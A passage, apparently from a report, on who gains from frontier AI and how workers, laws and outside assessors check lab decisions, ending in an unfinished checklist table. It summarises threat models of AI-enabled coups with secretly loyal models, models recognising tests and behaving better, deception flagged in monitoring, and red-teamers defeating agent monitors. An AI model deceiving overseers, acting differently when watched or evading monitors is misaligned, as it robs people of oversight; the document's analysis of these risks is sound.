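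A works council cannot forbid automation outright. If a company with more than 20 employees plans large job cuts, it must negotiate with the council, which can insist on compensation for those who lose their jobs, but the employer can still make the cuts. Compensation makes the employer bear part of the workers' loss, so automation becomes less attractive at the margin. The council's right over the monitoring of staff is also limited. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that wanted to stop staff using ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court's reason was that the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts.

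In its 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, which ended a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America won writers control over some uses of AI. A writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require it, so writers can refuse to use AI on a script, which most employees cannot do. A studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI, and it cannot use such material to reduce a writer's credit.

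Members of the writers' guild approved a four-year successor to their 2023 contract in April 2026, with 90.4% of 4,738 votes in favour, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) reports that it keeps the 2023 wording on AI. Studios must now inform the guild and negotiate if they use writers' work to train commercial AI systems, but they did not promise to pay for it. The directors' union won a rule that directors must oversee any footage made with AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DGA ratifies four-year contract with major studios* (2026). The writers' guild faced similar demands from its own West Coast staff, who were on strike that spring partly over protection from AI.

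California has passed a law that covers both union and non-union employees. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a "No Robo Bosses Act" in October 2025 because he considered it too broad (Bloomberg Law, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947. Unions sponsored the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

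From 1 July 2027, SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer may rely primarily on one if a person corroborates the result using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the employer must tell the employee that it relied on the system and, if asked, describe the personal data used. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors.

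The law will help most if the reviewer has time to look at the evidence. A manager with 200 recommendations to confirm by Friday could approve them with as little thought as an engineer who approves code without comment. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* points out that the new laws mostly govern the use of AI to dismiss or monitor workers, and do little about employers replacing workers with AI.

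A companion law, SB 951, addresses that question more directly. From January 2027, when automation wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, employers must state in the notice California already requires which jobs they are automating and with what kind of technology. Unions had sought 90 days' warning of AI layoffs, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). The state will publish summaries of the notices, which could show whether companies that credit AI to investors also name it when they dismiss staff. Employers will initially judge whether AI was a substantial cause, and some will have reasons to say it was not.

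### Whether a say changes outcomes

There is no evidence yet on California's laws, because neither has taken effect. The writers' agreements have changed what studios may do, but their effect on writers' jobs is hard to isolate. American film and television production shrank after 2023 for reasons that had little to do with AI, and no comparable group of writers worked without the rules.

The evidence from Germany covers a longer period, mostly before generative AI. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed research on works councils and worker-elected directors and found zero or small positive effects on wages, job security and productivity. This suggests that giving workers a say will neither cripple a company nor greatly change how workers fare. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023), Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and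 Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use technologies such as robots and data analytics. Representatives may make staff more willing to accept new technology, though well-run firms might just be more likely to have both.

Workers' representatives may have more influence over who is harmed by automation than over whether it happens. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Südekum and Woessner, 2021) found that industrial robots in Germany did not make existing manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs between 1994 and 2014. Many moved to different work at the same employer. Manufacturing jobs fell entirely because firms created fewer positions for young people entering the labour market, who could not yet vote for a works council. The study did not isolate the effect of works councils, so German employment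 law or a shortage of skilled staff may partly explain why existing workers kept their jobs.

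## Who gains money and power from these decisions

AI labs' owners and suppliers have made the largest visible gains from frontier AI. The owners' wealth depends on profits that investors expect in the future, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI covered its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026.

### Owners, staff and suppliers

Anthropic published its accounts when it sold shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from unnamed people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays its operating loss from the news site The Information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue did not grow for two months. Axios had reported an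 annualised figure of nearly $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources, which is hard to reconcile with $10 billion for the quarter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion, end of October | About $50 billion, end of November (unconfirmed) |
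| Valuation | Over $2 trillion on its first day of trading | $1.25 trillion in a funding round (press reports) |

The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the comparison is rough.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares, and it must record a loss when the notes become more valuable. Most of the reported loss therefore reflects a gain for investors.

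Staff have gained too. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*, Anthropic's existing shares would be worth about $1 trillion at $78 each. Employees' options and restricted shares, together with a reserve for matching charitable donations, would add roughly $400 billion, before subtracting what employees must pay to use their options.

Each of the seven founders offered 3.38 million shares, worth about $280 million at the final price of $83. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Keeping that pledge would make them much less rich, but they would still choose who got the money.

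Chipmakers and cloud companies have a more certain income, because they collect much of what the labs spend whether or not the labs ever make a profit, as long as the labs can keep paying. By November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It owes $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027, equal to 87% of its annualised revenue in October. In the third quarter OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Suppliers that also own shares in a lab, such as Nvidia and Google, would lose both a customer and their investment if it failed.

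### Customers and countries without a lab

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, roughly 5% of the value of the time saved. If the estimate is approximately right, the labs collect a small part of the value of their products. But saved time becomes profit only if somebody uses it well, and most respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey attributed no operating profit to AI.

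More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The share was just over 30% for the Global 2000, a worldwide list. A firm that cuts its costs with AI can keep the saving until its competitors cut theirs too. After that, customers should get some of it through lower prices.

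Consumers gain directly from free access. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which PYMNTS reports is 8.5% of its weekly users, so more than a billion use it for free. OpenAI's investors subsidise these free users, and the company introduced advertising this year to recover some of the cost.

Countries without a lab can buy the products but receive little of the labs' profits, wages or taxes. Fan and Nguyen find that AI use in developing economies is largely limited to a small group of professionals, and that people use AI less where English is not an official language. In a joint paper covering 135 countries, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank warn that AI may disrupt developing economies before it makes them more productive. For example, a company in London could replace a call centre in Manila with AI before most businesses in Manila could make good use of it.

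These countries also have little say over access. When the US commerce secretary restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, his letter covered every foreign national.

### Young workers and the case against AI

The best-known evidence that AI harms people entering the workforce is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

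Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations, so there is no sign of general job losses. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms did not dismiss more young people in exposed jobs, but they hired fewer of them.

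Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on whether people delegate tasks to Claude or work on them with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people often delegated tasks to Claude. In occupations where people mostly worked with Claude, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. If AI caused this pattern, the choice between automating tasks and helping people do them affects who gets hired as well as how people work.

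The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of people with degrees in each occupation reduced the difference to about 9 points. Education might be the explanation, or AI might be replacing the knowledge that degrees provide. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

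### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that earlier studies blamed AI for a fall in junior hiring that was caused by working from home. The effects of AI and remote work are easy to confuse because the same office jobs are exposed to both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed them separately, high exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI often became indistinguishable from zero.

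Their explanation is that juniors are partly an investment, and remote work makes it harder to supervise and teach them. In their model, the value of a junior to the firm is

(*s* + *λV*) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*)

where *s* is what the junior adds each year beyond their pay, *λ* is the yearly rate at which juniors become senior, *V* is the value of a senior, *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the rate at which juniors leave.

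Suppose *s* is $10,000, *V* is $200,000, *λ* is 0.25, *r* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.2. The junior is then worth $120,000 to the firm. If remote work slows learning so that *λ* falls to 0.15, the value drops to $100,000. It drops by the same amount if AI instead does enough of the junior's current work to reduce *s* to zero. The firm hires fewer juniors in either case, so an economist can't tell from hiring alone whether remote work or AI caused the decline.

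The timing suggests that remote work was at least the first cause of the decline in junior hiring. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before the release.

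But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work on their data, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. The gap has also kept widening through mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs held in the United States, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hires in four countries up to 2025. Both studies could be right if remote work reduced junior hiring first and AI became important later.

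Unemployment among recent graduates is weaker evidence for the AI explanation. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly US household survey to compare unemployment in summer 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, but they did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

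This contradicts the payroll study less directly than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. The survey also covers far fewer young graduates than ADP's records do, so it could miss a moderate effect.

Pay follows the same pattern as unemployment. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the Temple economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

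Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both entry-level and experienced staff over two years, with a larger reduction for entry-level staff. In an experiment, the study asked some managers about standardised tasks and others about tasks that needed judgement. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. These answers show intentions rather than actual hiring, and managers have overestimated AI's effect on their workforce before.

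Experienced workers may not be safe either. The IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports that employment in AI-vulnerable occupations was 3.6% lower after five years in regions with high demand for AI skills than in regions with less demand.

Better evidence would come from cases where only one of the two causes, AI or remote work, is present. If AI is responsible, junior hiring should fall in AI-exposed jobs that people do entirely on site, such as some bank processing work. If remote work is responsible, junior hiring should recover at firms that bring staff back to the office, even if they use a lot of AI. Researchers could also check whether hiring for a task falls soon after a model first becomes good at it.

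The most convincing test of AI's effect on hiring would compare similar firms that got AI tools at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't is not enough, because a firm that already plans to hire fewer people may buy AI for that reason.

### Power without the cooperation of many

People who do the work have some power because they can refuse to do it. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used this power to bring back Sam Altman by threatening to leave. If AI agents had been able to replace them, the directors could have ignored the threat.

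Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running. If AI could do that work, a head of state or the head of a lab might need very few people to cooperate in a coup.

AI could help a leader or small group gain power in several ways. A leader might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. A lab's chief executive, or a few staff, might secretly train a model to serve them, and that model might pass on the same loyalty to later models it helped train. A small group might have sole use of a much stronger model and apply it to strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks before anyone else could respond.

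The argument assumes that AI can replace the people who could now stop the plan by refusing to take part, and that it will obey the few who control it. The plan would fail if the model reliably refused illegal orders, and it might fail if rivals had models of similar strength. How long a lab uses a model internally before releasing it therefore matters for power as well as profit.

### Power that drains away

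*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need their work. Wages make up about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, more income would go to the owners of machines, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

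Each step in handing decisions to AI could look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm does it because its competitors have, and a government allows it because it wants the growth. Companies that profit can then lobby for rules that favour more automation. People might remain comfortable, or even get richer, while losing control of what the economy is for. In a worse case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

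This argument needs a stronger premise about work than the argument about coups does. It assumes that AI will become a better substitute for people across almost all of the economy, and that people's influence depends heavily on their usefulness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The link between influence and usefulness is also uncertain. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need everyone else's work.

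### Slow adoption, falling prices and broad access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. A new model can appear in months, but firms need time to reorganise their work, regulators to respond and people to learn what to trust. Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign them. On this view, thousands of employers, professions and public bodies decide how widely AI is used, and each can stop using it when it sees harm.

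AI has sped up the writing of code but done much less for finished products, which is consistent with this account. The account is a stronger argument against gradual disempowerment than against the fear of coups, because a coup would need only one organisation to adopt AI very quickly, and the AI labs are already doing so. Anthropic reported in its filing that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to its code, according to The Business Times.

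Falling prices also give more people access to AI's abilities. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. A small firm can now cheaply buy abilities that nobody could buy a few years ago, but so can everyone else. Gaining power over others requires an advantage, and the price of last year's model is poor evidence of who has the strongest one today.

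OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki claim that broad access to AI spreads power. They are right that a model available to a billion people concentrates power less than one reserved for a single ruler. It can help a tenant argue with a landlord, or a journalist search a government's records. But people who use OpenAI's hosted models don't control them. The company can change how the models behave, raise prices or close accounts, and its staff use new models first. Broad access therefore expands what people can do more than it expands their say over AI, unless they can also download the model or choose between good alternatives.

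### Remedies and the decisions they would change

| Remedy | Decision it would change | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Public equity or dividends | Who owns the labs and receives their profits | Citizens of the country that holds the shares |
| Taxes | Whether an employer buys software or pays a person | Workers, and whoever receives the revenue |
| Antitrust | Which takeovers, investments and supply deals go ahead | Customers and smaller competitors |
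| Public computing | Who can train and study large models | Universities, small firms and countries without a lab |
| Worker representation | How an employer introduces AI and who bears the cost | Existing employees |

Public equity would give citizens part of the gain that now goes to investors and staff, though each person's share may be disappointingly small. A 10% stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $325 billion. If a fund paid out 4% of that each year, each of 340 million Americans would get about $38 a year. The main objection is that a government with shares in a lab, even non-voting shares, would lose money by delaying its models, which could make it a worse regulator.

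Taxes could correct the American tax system's bias towards equipment and software over labour. A tax on AI use would do this poorly because it does not distinguish automation from augmentation. In the earlier billing-dispute example, AI cost $4 a case whether or not a person checked the answer, so a 10% tax would add 40 cents to both options and would not affect the employer's choice between them. A higher tax on profits would avoid this problem, but it would raise little from labs that operate at a loss, and companies can move profits abroad.

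Antitrust authorities could block a lab's purchase of a competitor or stop chip suppliers from favouring the labs they partly own. Customers would have more choice, and it would be harder for any one lab to get far ahead. But more competition may also make each lab more afraid to slow down. An authority that wanted both competition and caution would have to let labs agree on safety but forbid them to agree on prices.

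Public computing would let researchers and smaller countries build models that no company wants to build, but it is hard to fund on the scale of a frontier lab. In 2025, the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, less than a third of what Anthropic alone must pay for computing and infrastructure in a single year. A public centre could still be very useful for testing models or training smaller ones in neglected languages, but it probably would not give the public its own frontier lab.

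Worker representation changes the decision that affects jobs most directly, and it can give staff a share of the gains before the employer spends them. Its main weakness is that young people who have not yet been hired have no vote in the workplace. Representatives could bargain for a minimum number of trainees, but their members would have to accept that some of the money would go to people who are not yet members.

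## How employees and outside assessors can check the decisions

A lab's employees and outside assessors can check its decisions without owning shares in it or waiting for a lawsuit. To do this well, they need to see the evidence behind a decision and have enough independence that the lab cannot punish an unwelcome finding by cutting their pay or replacing them. They also need to be free to publish their findings, and a bad finding must lead to a consequence, such as a delayed release or a penalty.

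Few checks meet all four conditions. METR had good evidence when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR was also free to publish an adverse conclusion. It objected, for example, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it poor evidence of the overall risk. But METR had no power to make Anthropic correct the report or change how it used its models.

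### What employees can do

Employees usually know more about a decision than any outsider, although each of them sees only part of the company. They are also less independent, because the lab pays them, often partly in shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI had clauses that let it take back stock options and required employees to stay silent, according to The Decoder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company.

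Resigning makes it easier to speak but ends a person's access to new evidence. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. Their departures drew attention to the company's priorities but left fewer people inside who were likely to object to later decisions. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about where AI was heading, lawmakers took notice, but this did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

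A letter lets employees object together without leaving. The 2023 letter brought back Sam Altman because almost the whole staff threatened to resign, a threat that is harder to organise over a single release. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and asked for whistleblower protection, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Staff published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. It may have influenced executives, since Dario Amodei gave his September essay a very similar title, but the Hugging Face breach also became public that July and may have done more to change their minds.

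### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

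OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three researchers had described. They said the firings were unrelated to the researchers' raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company did not publish its evidence, citing employment privacy, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

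The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly with assessors, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know what the three shared, or with whom, cannot tell which conversations with an assessor are safe. A cautious employee would say less, and the assessor would not know what had been left out.

The three fired employees wrote to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and others, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor models. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations but stood by the dismissals. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement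 with METR in November, though it was narrower than METR wanted.

### Complaint channels and legal protection

An internal complaint can reach people who have the power to stop a release, and it lets an employee raise a concern without exposing trade secrets. But its effectiveness depends on who receives it and whether they can identify the person who made it. During the investigation that preceded Altman's return to OpenAI's board in 2024, employees had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a *Washington Post* report that Transformer relays.

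Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The developer must tell the employee who made the report each month what it is doing about it. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

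SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against these employees for taking such concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This would help an employee whose company had given no written reasons.

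The list of protected recipients does not include journalists or assessors such as METR. The law also covers only employees whose work concerns these risks, so a salesperson who discovers that the company misled a customer about a safety test would have to rely on other laws. The law counts a danger as catastrophic only if it could cause harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An employee who thought a release review was careless might therefore need to show that the company had also broken the law, for instance by ignoring its own published framework.

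Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Unlike SB 53, his bill covered independent contractors as well as employees. Contractors do some of a lab's testing and may see failures that its employees do not.

### Why assessors want to work inside the labs

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups looked at dangers such as deception and cyberattacks. Such tests can show what a model does in a particular experiment but reveal little about how the company trained it, uses it internally or decided to release it.

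Experiments have also become harder to interpret. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, pointed out in May that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all written in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Assessors can sometimes tell from a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test, but a more capable model may not write this down. Records of how models behaved during training and everyday internal use would give assessors another way to check.

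Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research saw some records of this kind when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

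### METR at Anthropic

After Amodei and Altman pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets, but evaluators sometimes needed the same information to judge the risk.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced an agreement that gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without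 revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that the company encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. An evaluator in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's permission but sees less than METR does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

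METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free computing and access to models, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It therefore does not depend on Anthropic to pay its salaries, but Anthropic chose METR and can decide whether to renew its access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid a quarrel with the company it assesses.

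The other main limit is the number of staff. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

Some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 or so transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags each week show a model deceiving its supervisors, and six assessors each read 50 transcripts a day for five days. If they choose at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 20 is

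1 − (1 − 20/100,000)^1,500 ≈ 26%

Assessors can check decisions better by choosing where to look or by using AI to read everything, but the results depend on how well they choose and how good the AI is.

A few people with a narrow task can still find serious problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

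### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessments in the White House Accord. As thezvi points out, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
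| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and training data; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records from that run | Public reporting is one of the programme's aims |
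| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and safety cases | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than a check, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers fix their models. According to a report by The Information that thezvi relays, OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence.

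Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because outsiders already know least about those models. But the SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Its members have the clearest power of any readers to act on an assessment, because they can halt a release. They could also compare the assessors' findings with what OpenAI's leadership had told them.

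The detailed terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI affect what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline. If no document records this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limits Apollo's conclusions.

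Employees who are not on OpenAI's approved list can approach the assessors, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to criticise a manager would probably keep quiet. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show who pressed for a release and who had doubts.

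OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since each additional person with access to a model's training records is another possible source of a leak. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, although the key only gave access to public models.

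*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles it set out in September. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less sense for a finding that a release decision was badly made, because customers may already be using the model by the time they learn of the finding.

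The four assessments are mostly about models, tests and monitors. thezvi notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be their largest omission. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. It would come much closer to checking the people who make release decisions, because it would include information on how test results influence those decisions.

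### Auditing the decision itself

Banks and listed companies commonly have internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lab might do the same.

A chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors would then examine three kinds of control. For the model itself, they might check whether tests for dangerous abilities were reliable. For the surrounding systems, they might check whether staff could cut off an escaped agent. For governance, they would interview people and trace documents to find out whether the right person had approved a release with the right information.

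Governance audits are the cheapest of the three and interfere least with the work. They could have caught the GPT-4 tests in India, which lacked the required approval. But a company can have good paperwork and still have poor engineering. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and written procedures in 2017 but failed to repair a known flaw, which attackers then exploited. An auditor who found a signed approval for a model would still need to check that the safeguards it described were working.

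A yearly audit may also be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major release roughly every 110 days, at which a lab would make about three release decisions between audits. They suggest shorter reviews after an incident or an unexpected change. These reviews could take six to eight weeks and would give less complete assurance. They also favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The executive could see the most sensitive material, and the specialists would make the result more credible.

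An internal auditor has better access than almost any outsider but works for the company and usually can't publish. The audit's value therefore depends on whether the directors act on it. If they also sit on the boards of several other companies, or owe their seats to the chief executive, they may read an adverse report and do nothing.

The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk controls are adequate, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The companies can choose who does the assessment. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but does not require it to hire any.

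Two other California bills would do more to create a market for outside audits. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against some lawsuits. Developers might have chosen the most lenient body. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state from January 2027 before doing audits required by state law. Registration would make auditors easier to hold to account, but another law would have to require the audits.

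### A checklist for the next release

The table applies eight questions to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They would also work for another lab, with its own committees and documents in place of OpenAI's.

| Question | Document to ask for | What is public about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
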